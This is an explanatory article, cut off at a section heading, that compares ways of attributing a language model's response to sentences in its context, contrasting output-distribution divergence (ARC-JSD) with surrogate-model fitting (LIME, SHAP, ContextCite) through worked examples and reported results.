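# Attributing a language model's response to its context: output-distribution divergence compared with surrogate models

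## What it means to attribute a model's response to its context

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a text supplied to a language model led the model to produce a particular response. The supplied text, or context, might be a news article a user has pasted in, or a set of passages a search system has fetched to help with a question (retrieval-augmented generation). Someone who wants to check the answer, or find out why it is wrong, would like to know which sentences to look at. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the task and gave it its usual form, in which the context is divided into pieces, most often sentences, and each piece is scored by its importance to the response.

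The basic experiment is to delete a sentence from the context, run the model again, and see what changes. Methods differ mainly in how they define the change and how many deletions they need to measure it.

### How a model scores a response it has already written

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one, and together they form the output distribution at that position. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study in *Attributing Response to Context*, the distribution covers a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. To write a response, a model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats this with a new distribution until it reaches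 a token that marks the end.

Attribution uses the same machinery, except that the response already exists and stays fixed. Call the context C, the user's query Q and the response R, with tokens r₁ to rₘ. The model receives the context, the query and the response itself, and at each position one reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response:

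$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})$$

The model computes all m factors in a single forward pass, meaning one run over its input, because it doesn't have to generate any new text.

An ablation deletes one or more sentences from C and repeats the calculation with the same R. For example, a model might give the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 with the full context, so the response has probability 0.72. If deleting one sentence lowers the second token's probability to 0.5 and leaves the first token's unchanged, the response's probability falls to 0.40.

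Supplying the response so far makes this comparison possible. If the model wrote a fresh answer after each deletion, the new answer might open with different words, and its fifth token would not correspond to the fifth token of the old one. When the original tokens are supplied, the two runs differ only in the missing sentence. This also lets a method score part of a response. To attribute one statement in a long answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the probability of that statement's tokens alone and supply everything the model wrote before it. However, a token that the earlier words of the response already make nearly certain will show little change, even if those words depended heavily on the context.

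The usual way to remove part of the context is to delete it, because a language model can process a shorter prompt as readily as a longer one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a placeholder could replace the text instead.

### Cause and support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names two easily confused meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it, or implying it. Contributive attribution means finding sources that affected the model's behaviour. For the contributive kind, Worledge and colleagues considered training documents, so their comparison was with a model trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where the comparison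 is far easier to make because removing a sentence from a prompt requires no retraining.

A sentence in the context can cause an answer without supporting it if the model misreads the sentence. Suppose the context contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932, four years after its designer died." A user asks when the designer died, and the model answers 1936 because it adds four years instead of subtracting them. The sentence caused that answer, and the probability of "1936" would drop sharply without it, but the sentence implies 1928. A search for supporting sentences would therefore find nothing, while a search for causes would find the sentence the model misread, which a person correcting the mistake needs to see.

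Conversely, a context can support a response without causing it. A context may state that Paris is the capital of France, but the model may answer "Paris" with or without that sentence, because it learned the fact in training. The sentence supports the answer but had little to do with producing it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adopts two terms from Wallat and colleagues for this distinction. A citation is correct if the cited passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. When a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to agree, the citation can be correct without being faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Checking the claim against the passage cannot detect it, because the passage does support the claim.

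Worledge and colleagues point out that support does not depend on which model wrote the answer. If two models produce the same sentence, the same passages corroborate it. But one model may have drawn the sentence from the context and the other from its training, so establishing cause requires running the model under altered conditions, not just reading the context and the response side by side. A contributive method can therefore correctly give every sentence in the context a low score when the answer came entirely from the model's training.

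### Turning distributions into a number

Each ablated run produces an output distribution at every token of the response. To score a context sentence, a method has to reduce these distributions to a single number. A vocabulary of two tokens, "two" and "four", is enough to show the options. The query is how many wings a mosquito has, and the response contains "two". With the full context, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "four" a probability of 0.1; call this distribution P. Without the sentence about wings, it gives each token 0.5; call this Q′. Logarithms below are base 2, so the units are bits.

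The plainest reading is the **log-probability** of the response token, which is log 0.9 = −0.15 with the full context and log 0.5 = −1 without the sentence. The difference is the log-probability drop:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q) = -0.15 - (-1) = 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

Here C∖s is the context without sentence s. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the drop for a long response is the sum of the drops at its tokens. A positive drop means the sentence made the response more likely, and a negative drop means it made the response less likely. Some authors discard the sign. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) scores individual words of a prompt by the absolute change in average log-probability per token, on the ground that a change in either direction shows the response depended on the word.

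The **logit** is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit equals log 9 = 3.17 for a probability of 0.9, and zero for a probability of 0.5. A linear formula can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is better suited to predicting logits, which can take any real value, than probabilities.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_t P(t) \log P(t)$$

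The sum runs over all tokens t. The full-context distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the ablated one has 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens, so deleting the sentence made the model's output more uncertain. Entropy describes one distribution at a time, and two quite different distributions can have the same entropy, so comparing them requires a divergence.

The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average, under P, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities:

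$$KL(P \,\|\, Q') = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q'(t)} = 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.74 bits, so the direction matters. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If the ablated run had given "two" a probability of 0.001, the divergence from P would have been 8.5 bits, and with a probability of zero it would be infinite.

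The **Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD)** removes both features by comparing each distribution with their average, M. In the example M gives "two" 0.7 and "four" 0.3, and so:

$$JSD(P, Q') = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q' \,\|\, M) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.168 + 0.126) = 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

JSD also equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q′. Swapping P and Q′ doesn't change the result. JSD can't exceed 1 bit, because M always contains half of P, so the ratio P/M is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1, and the same goes for Q′. In the extreme case above, where KL divergence was 8.5 bits, JSD is 0.75 bits. The bound holds even for distributions that put their probability on different outcomes (*Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, 2025). With natural logarithms, the same limit is log 2, or about 0.69. The limit applies at each position,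 so JSD summed over a response of m tokens can reach m bits.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the response token's probability determines the other token's, so a divergence adds little information. With 152,000 tokens, the response token's probability no longer determines the others. A divergence uses the probabilities of all the tokens at each position, while the log-probability drop uses only the response token's.

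### Two choices that define a method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 methods that explain a model's behaviour by removing parts of its input. It finds that three choices specify each method: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each part's influence. The first choice is close to settled for context attribution, where most methods delete the text. The remaining choices are which quantity to measure, and which ablations to run and how to combine their results.

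The number can be the probability of the response, expressed as a log-probability or a logit, or a divergence. If the model returns only text, the method can have it write a new response after each ablation and measure how closely the new response resembles the original. *TokenSHAP* (2024) does this with cosine similarity between word-frequency vectors of the two responses.

As for the ablations, the simplest scheme is leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn from the full context and takes the resulting change as that sentence's score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score as the log-probability drop, and computing it takes one forward pass for the full context plus one for every sentence. Other schemes delete several sentences together. A context of 20 sentences allows only 20 single deletions but more than a million different subsets, so these methods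 usually work from a sample. They record each ablation as a row of ones and zeros, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it goes, and then fit a formula such as

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

to the numbers that the runs produced. Here d is the number of sentences, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ serves as the score of sentence i. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the language model's behaviour under ablation. The approach descends from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 to explain the predictions of classifiers. SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee a year later, scores each part of an input by its Shapley value: the part's marginal effect averaged over all orders in which one could add the parts.

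The number used to measure the model's output and the set of ablations can be chosen independently. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) builds this separation into a system called MExGen. One component, the scalarizer, turns the model's output into a number. Another uses that number to apply leave-one-out, C-LIME (a LIME-like fit), or L-SHAP (a Shapley-like average restricted to neighbouring pieces of text). Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices of existing ones. Divergence has also been combined with many subsets before, in work on supervised prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) describes SHAP-KL, a method by Jethani and colleagues that values each subset of the input by how close its prediction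 is, in KL divergence, to the prediction from the whole input, and then computes Shapley values from those results.

| Number read from each run | One sentence removed at a time | Many subsets, then a fit or an average |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original response | Leave-one-out log-probability drop, which AttriBoT by Liu and colleagues approximates | ContextCite by Cohen-Wang and colleagues; C-LIME and L-SHAP with log-probability, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues |
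| Divergence between output distributions | ARC-JSD by Li and colleagues | SHAP-KL, as Watson and colleagues describe it |
| Similarity of a newly written response | Leave-one-out with a text-only scalarizer, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues | *TokenSHAP* |

A few methods don't fit the table well. One is MIRAGE, by Qi and colleagues, which compares the model's distributions with and without the context to find which tokens of the response depend on it. It then traces those tokens back to the context with gradients, which measure sensitivity to very small changes in the input. Its scores for individual pieces of context therefore don't come from ablations.

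Researchers have taken three positions on these choices. Li and colleagues argue for removing each sentence once and measuring how far the whole output distribution shifts, as their method ARC-JSD does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who developed ContextCite, argue for running the model on many versions of the context with random parts removed, then fitting a linear surrogate to the probability of the response. Liu and colleagues favor the leave-one-out drop in log-probability and object only to the compute it requires, so their method, AttriBoT, estimates the drop without running the full model on every removal. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) has the same aim and adds a mathematical guarantee on the error. AttriBoT is therefore based on the same removals as ARC-JSD but, like ContextCite, uses the probability of the response rather than the whole output distribution.

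## The case for measuring the shift in the output distribution

When a model writes "two", it also gives some probability to "four", "six" and every other token in its vocabulary, and a sentence in the context can change all of these probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's influence by its effect on the whole distribution, not only on the probability of the token the model wrote.

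### From shortened contexts to deleted sentences

The argument for comparing whole distributions is older than context attribution. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, studied how a model's prediction of a token changes as it sees more of the preceding text. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context, and compared each prediction with the one from the longest context:

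$$D(c) = KL(P_{\max} \,\|\, P_c)$$

P_c is the output distribution when the model sees only the last c tokens. An alternative would be to track the probability of the token that actually came next, but according to the paper, this ignores the many other plausible continuations the distribution may contain.

A context token's importance is the fall in D(c) when the context grows just enough to include it. In one test passage, an owl swoops through a dining-room window, and a man then explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". The tokens "owl" and "swoop" both produced large falls for the prediction "birds". These scores depend on order, because a token scores high only if it adds something the text after it lacks. An early mention of the owl would score low if a later mention had already provided the same information. Cífka and Liutkus concede that, for text a model generated itself,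 one might prefer a measure that depends on the generated token.

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework called PECoRe, which first identifies context-sensitive tokens. A model translates a sentence with the preceding sentences as context, then processes the same translation without them. Tokens count as context-sensitive if their predictions shift by at least one standard deviation more than the average for that sentence. To find the words responsible, PECoRe takes the token the model would have rated most likely without context and uses gradients to measure how strongly each context word shifts the prediction toward the actual token and away from that alternative.

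For the first step, Sarti and colleagues tried several measures of the shift, but only KL divergence used the full distribution. They tested the measures on English-to-French translations in which people had marked the words that depended on context. KL divergence did at least as well as the measures based on the translated token's probability. PECoRe also found errors that nobody had thought to look for. One model translated the match score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to "10:00", a time of day in the previous sentence. A search for supporting text would probably miss this link, because the time of day doesn't support the score.

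*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapted this procedure to answers based on retrieved documents. Its method, MIRAGE, computes the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the documents at each token of the answer. For each token whose divergence exceeds a threshold, it finds the gradient of the difference between that token's probability and the probability of the token the model would have predicted without the documents. It keeps the context tokens with the largest gradients, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) makes the same comparison during generation, using JSD. It treats a low divergence as a sign that the context does not materially change the next token, but also checks the model's confidence before ignoring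 the context.

Removing the whole context shows which response tokens depend on it, but not which sentences they depend on. To identify those sentences, PECoRe and MIRAGE use gradients, while ARC-JSD deletes one sentence at a time.

### How ARC-JSD works

Li and colleagues first released ARC-JSD in May 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The procedure is short:

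1. Run the model on the full context, the query and the response, and record the output distribution at every response token.
2. Delete one sentence from the context and run the model again on the same response.
3. At each response token, compute the JSD between the two distributions, then add up the results to get the sentence's score.
4. Restore the sentence, repeat with the next one, and rank all the sentences by score.

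In symbols, with Pⱼ for the full-context distribution at token j and Pⱼ∖s for the distribution without sentence s:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} JSD(P_j, P_j^{\setminus s})$$

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the mosquito question. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was given an encyclopedia passage and answered, "A mosquito has two wings." The top-ranked sentence lists the insect's body parts, including "a pair of wings". Within the response, the token "two" had the largest divergence. This makes sense because "A mosquito has" follows from the question and "wings" is easy to predict from the words before it, so only the number needed a source. The top-ranked sentence doesn't contain the word "two", so a search for matching words would have missed the connection.

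The same pattern appears in a longer answer about who founded the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company. The divergence was highest at "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re", which are fragments of the founders' names, Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.

One of their medical examples shows how the ranking can help explain a mistake. The context lists two serious side effects of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and separately warns against taking the drugs in pregnancy because they can cause birth defects. When asked why pregnant women should avoid them, the model wrongly presented the two side effects as consequences of taking the drugs during pregnancy. The sentence about pregnancy scored 20.31 and the sentence about side effects, which the model had misapplied, scored 16.71, while the lowest-ranked sentence scored 1.05.

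Li and colleagues suggest that the ranked list could help to trace a model's reasoning through questions with several steps, but in another example the list nearly missed a step. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had to identify a member of the band Ratata and then find his birth date. The sentence with the date scored 18.64, but the one that identifies Mauro Scocco as the band's singer scored only 0.11. Another sentence also links Scocco to the band, so deleting one mention probably left the model with enough information to identify him.

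The scores are hard to interpret. When Gemma2-2B answered the shipbuilding question with just "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", the top sentence scored 41.86. JSD is at most one bit per token, so that score would require at least 42 tokens, more than the answer has. The published scores must therefore be on a different scale from the formula. A constant scaling factor would leave the rankings unchanged, but it would change the meaning of any fixed threshold.

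### Reasons for preferring it

ARC-JSD needs no training, surrogate model or gradients, and it doesn't assume that the effects of different sentences add up. Li and colleagues argue that a linear surrogate can miss or smooth over non-additive effects. ARC-JSD measures the effect of each deletion directly, so it has no fitting error. However, it only deletes sentences one at a time from the full context, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting two together.

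Comparing distributions can also detect influence that leaves the wording of an answer unchanged. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) defines a document's influence as the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without that document. Their software didn't expose token probabilities, so they had the model write a new answer without each document and compared its words and citations with those of the original. They also proved how the two approaches are related.

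Suppose the model always picks its most probable token, and with the full context gives that token a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the model picks a different token after the deletion, the original token's probability can now be at most one half. It has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$KL \geq 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)^2$$

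in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For a model that was 95% sure of its token, the divergence is at least 0.4 nats. A changed answer therefore guarantees a shift in the distribution, but the reverse isn't true. A token's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and the model would still pick it.

This is a good argument against methods that only compare texts, but a weaker one for using the whole distribution, because the log-probability drop would also capture a fall from 0.95 to 0.55. The stronger reasons for using the whole distribution are Cífka and Liutkus's point about other plausible continuations and the result for KL in translation.

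*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a sum over 152,000 tokens isn't mostly made up of meaningless changes among unlikely ones. The researchers used JSD to compare a model's predictions for prompts that do and don't reveal the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the total. These were mostly the beginnings of content words associated with the identity, not function words. The researchers chose JSD over KL partly because JSD is bounded, as did Li and colleagues. The bound prevents a single token with a near-zero probability in the ablated run from dominating a sentence's score.

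Because ARC-JSD computes a divergence at every response token, it also shows which parts of the response depend on a context sentence. Abbas and colleagues provide evidence that this detail is useful. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages and recorded whether the model reported the altered fact or the original one from memory. They then tested how well ten attribution methods could distinguish the two kinds of answer, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Contrasting the predictions with and without context at the disputed token scored 0.79 on average, and JSD at that token did about as well as their own measure. Two methods that spread the contrast over the whole sentence scored 0.70 and 0.67. ARC-JSD ranks context sentences by their divergence summed over the response, so the ranking may hide a difference visible at a single token.

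When removing any sentence hardly changes the distributions, Li and colleagues conclude that the model answered from its training or that the passages were irrelevant. They suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which is roughly the median noise. Flagging the answer is more honest than presenting the highest-scoring sentence as its source.

The threshold needs care, though. If the context states a fact twice, deleting either statement may change the output little, so both can score low even if the model relied on them. The score is also a sum over tokens, so in a 200-token response, an average shift of just 0.0001 bits per token reaches 0.02.

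### Looking for the components responsible

Li and colleagues use the same divergence to look inside the model. Their models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result. Each of these components adds its output to a running vector, which the model converts into an output distribution after the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final conversion to intermediate vectors. It roughly shows which tokens a component favours.

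ARC-JSD first identifies the most influential context sentence. Li and colleagues then run the model with and without that sentence, apply the logit lens to each head and MLP, and compute the JSD between the two distributions. The components with the highest scores have outputs that depend most on the sentence. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers, and the highest-scoring MLPs in the middle and later ones. In the mosquito example, the probability of "two" rose sharply after the MLPs in layers 26 and 27. The logit lens showed the Chinese equivalents of "has" and "wings" before the English words appeared, probably because Qwen2's training included a great deal of Chinese.

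To check the ranking, Li and colleagues computed a second measure, semantic gain, which is how much closer the logit-lens prediction moves to the actual response token when a component adds its output. They report strong agreement between the two measures, but they compared each ranking with a consensus ranking that averages both. Any ranking tends to correlate with an average that includes it, so this is weak confirmation.

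Switching components off is a better test. Masking the ten highest-ranked attention heads changed the responses by an average JSD of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, although the random results varied widely. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, disabling higher-scoring components also reduced attribution accuracy more than disabling lower-scoring ones.

The most ambitious test tried to reduce errors. Li and colleagues selected 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several documents, on which Qwen2-7B-Instruct hadn't given a truthful answer. They multiplied the outputs of the top five heads and MLPs by

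$$0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{sigmoid}(G)$$

where G is the component's semantic gain and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This weakens a component more if it pushes the prediction away from the response token. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the correct answer even though the attributed context contained it.

| Setup | Hallucination rate | Factual F1 |
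|---|---|---|
| No gating | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Top five heads and MLPs gated | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Five random heads and MLPs gated | 12.7% | 69.4 |

F1 measures how much the answers overlap with the correct ones. The comparison with random gating is important because almost any change to a model might correct some answers in a sample chosen for its errors. Random gating barely reduced hallucinations and made the answers less accurate, so the choice of components to weaken seems to matter.

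The improvement amounts to only about ten of 200 answers, from one model on one dataset. The sample left out questions that the model had answered truthfully, so the test can't show whether gating would spoil good answers. The gate also combines JSD with semantic gain, and it is unclear how much JSD contributed without a comparison to a gate that selects components by semantic gain alone. Even a much larger improvement would mainly support the ranking of components and wouldn't show that ARC-JSD ranks context sentences correctly.

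### Divergence applied to reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so researchers can ask which steps mattered, much as they do for retrieved sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked this about 20 chains of thought that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

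For each sentence, the model continued the text 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, writing a new sentence in its place. Only replacements that differed in meaning from the original were kept. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. Unlike ARC-JSD, this method compares distributions over final answers, and the model writes new text each time. The measure therefore includes the effects a sentence has through later sentences, and those effects are hard to see when the response is fixed.

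In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it started converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations rose sharply at that sentence. An older technique, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, didn't detect the change because the model hadn't yet done the calculation. Across the dataset, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps influenced the final answer more than sentences in which it calculated.

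Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method closer to ARC-JSD. They kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured the KL divergence at the tokens of each later sentence. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Part of the disagreement is noise, and blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. But the methods also measure different things, since blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect. ARC-JSD also keeps the text fixed, so it too can miss a sentence's indirect effects.

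*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, from November 2026, applies JSD to single words. For each word in a chain of thought, the researchers deleted one earlier word at a time and measured the shift in the next-token distribution. Most deletions had little effect, but a few caused large shifts, sometimes when the deleted word was far from the later one, so influence didn't fade steadily with distance.

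The researchers didn't treat a large JSD as sufficient evidence of influence, because the shift might involve only tokens unrelated to the word the model wrote. They called a word a pivot word if deleting it changed the model's top choice for the next word, and the word the model actually wrote was the top choice either before or after the deletion. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant" the top choice at 12.1%. They then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot word would change the next word. Depending on the model and dataset, Qwen models wrongly said no for 31% to 80% of pivot words, and Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Asking a model what influenced it is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the influence.

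Deleting a word like "and" can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the broken grammar may cause some of the shift. Deleting whole sentences mostly avoids this problem.

Testing every pair of words takes a lot of computation, so for whole responses the researchers switched from JSD to the change in average log-probability. They used this score to find the most influential prompt word among those the model classified as irrelevant, suppressed it, and generated a new answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B from 72.3% to 81.2%. When they suppressed the most influential word without checking whether the model classified it as irrelevant, accuracy fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation.

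## The case for fitting a surrogate model to many ablated runs

Researchers fit a surrogate model to many runs, each with a random set of sentences deleted, to estimate what happens when two sentences are missing at once and how much a sentence matters in a shorter context. Deleting sentences one at a time doesn't show either of these. Each sentence's weight in the surrogate reflects its effect in many different contexts, and the surrogate can also predict the effect of deletions that nobody has tried.

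### LIME: a linear fit around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier without looking inside it. The method describes a text by listing which of its words are present. It deletes random sets of words, records the probability that the classifier gives each shortened text, and fits a linear formula ĝ that minimises

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big(f(v) - \hat{g}(v)\big)^2$$

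Here f(v) is the classifier's probability for the shortened text v. The factor π(v) shrinks as v gets further from the original, so a text that lacks two words counts for more than one that lacks twenty. This makes the fit local. A linear formula may describe the classifier's behaviour near one text even though the classifier's behaviour over all possible texts may be far too complicated for one. LIME also limits the number of words with non-zero weights, so that a person can read the explanation.

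In one test, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula will fail if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the original text. They point out that one can measure how well the formula fits the sampled texts and report this to the user. One of their timing tests, with 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a small classifier, but that many samples would require a great deal of computation with a large language model.

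### SHAP: choosing the weighting

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weighting by judgement, and a different weighting can produce different scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead started from three properties that scores should have. For context sentences, these are:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, plus a constant for the empty context, add up to the model's output with the full context.
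- **Missingness:** a sentence that isn't in the context gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a sentence contributes at least as much as before to every subset of the others, its score doesn't fall.

They proved that only one set of scores in a linear formula of this kind has all three properties: the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. For sentence i in a context of d sentences, the Shapley value is

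$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where S runs over every subset of the other sentences. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before i.

Suppose an answer needs two facts from two sentences, and the model's output rises by 6 units when both are present but not at all when only one is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 6, for a total of 12, although the two together raised the output by only 6. Shapley values average the increase from adding each sentence over every order in which the sentences can be added. The sentence added second gets the full 6, and each is second in half of the orders, so each scores 3.

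The formula needs the model's output for every subset of sentences, and d sentences have 2ᵈ subsets, because each sentence can be in or out. For 98 sentences, that is about 3 × 10²⁹ runs. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a weighted linear fit like LIME's gives exactly the Shapley values if the weighting is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

where |v| is the number of sentences kept. With 20 sentences, a subset of one or 19 has a weight of 0.05, and a subset of ten has a weight of about one millionth. The weight is infinite for the empty and full contexts, which forces the formula to match both. An exact answer still requires every subset, but the fit also works on a sample. This version, Kernel SHAP, gives approximate Shapley values from a manageable number of runs.

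### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to generated text. ContextCite has four steps:

1. Choose random subsets of the context sentences, keeping or deleting each sentence with probability one half.
2. Run the model on each shortened context with the original response, and record the response's probability.
3. Convert each probability to a logit.
4. Fit a linear formula to the logits with LASSO, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

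LASSO is a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. For n runs with logits y₁ to yₙ, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the runs. The second part is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so a sentence gets a non-zero weight only if this improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 throughout.

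A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A context has three sentences, which give a museum's opening date, its designer and the closing time of its café. A user asks who designed the museum and when it opened, and the model answers correctly. Four runs give these results, with logarithms in base 2:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the response | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.889 | 3 |
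| Opening date only | 0.111 | −3 |
| Designer only | 0.059 | −4 |
| Café only | 0.001 | −10 |

Without the penalty, the formula has four unknowns, a constant and three weights, so four runs determine it exactly. Each sentence is present in two runs and absent from two, which makes the weights easy to find: take the average logit with the sentence and subtract the average logit without it. For the opening date, this is

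$$w_{\text{date}} = \frac{3 + (-3)}{2} - \frac{(-4) + (-10)}{2} = 0 - (-7) = 7$$

The same calculation gives 6 for the designer and 0 for the café, and the constant is −10. With λ at 0.01, LASSO would reduce the first two weights to 6.96 and 5.96.

The formula can now predict the results of runs that nobody has made. Deleting only the opening date should give a logit of −10 + 6 + 0 = −4, or a probability of about 0.06. Running the model on that context would test this prediction.

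Logits suit a linear formula better than probabilities do, but the weights no longer correspond to changes in the model's actual output, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. In the example, the opening date always adds 7 to the logit. Adding the date to the café sentence raises the response's probability from 0.001 to 0.11, while adding it to the other two sentences raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.89.

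### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

In their main illustration, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica, divided into 98 pieces, and asked about the weather there in January. They fitted the surrogate to just 32 runs. The two largest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, belonged to sentences about temperatures at McMurdo Station and on the Antarctic Peninsula. The next largest was 3.06, and the heading "Ice shelves" had a weight of −1.71.

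The model had misread one of the two top sentences. It answered that January temperatures at McMurdo range from −26°C to −3°C, but the article gives −26°C as the average for August and −3°C as the average for January. Someone who followed the weights back to the article would find the mistake.

Ordinary regression couldn't determine these weights, because the formula has 99 unknowns and infinitely many solutions fit the 32 results. LASSO can select one by favouring solutions in which most weights are zero, which is reasonable if the response depends on only a few sentences. Each sentence has its own pattern of presence and absence across the 32 runs. There are more than four billion possible patterns but only 4,753 pairs of sentences, so if the response depends on just two sentences, another pair is unlikely to explain the results equally well.

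To test the assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. When the model summarised news articles, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences. When it answered questions from Wikipedia pages, some of which had hundreds of sentences, 95% of statements had at most six. This count may miss sentences that repeat one another.

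Statistical theory supports the same conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that if only k of d sentences matter, the number of random runs needed grows in proportion to k log d. Doubling the length of the context therefore adds few runs, but doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the total. Because the theory gives only a rate of growth, it can't guarantee that 32 runs will be enough for a particular response.

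The assumption holds less well for smaller pieces of text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

### What the surrogate adds

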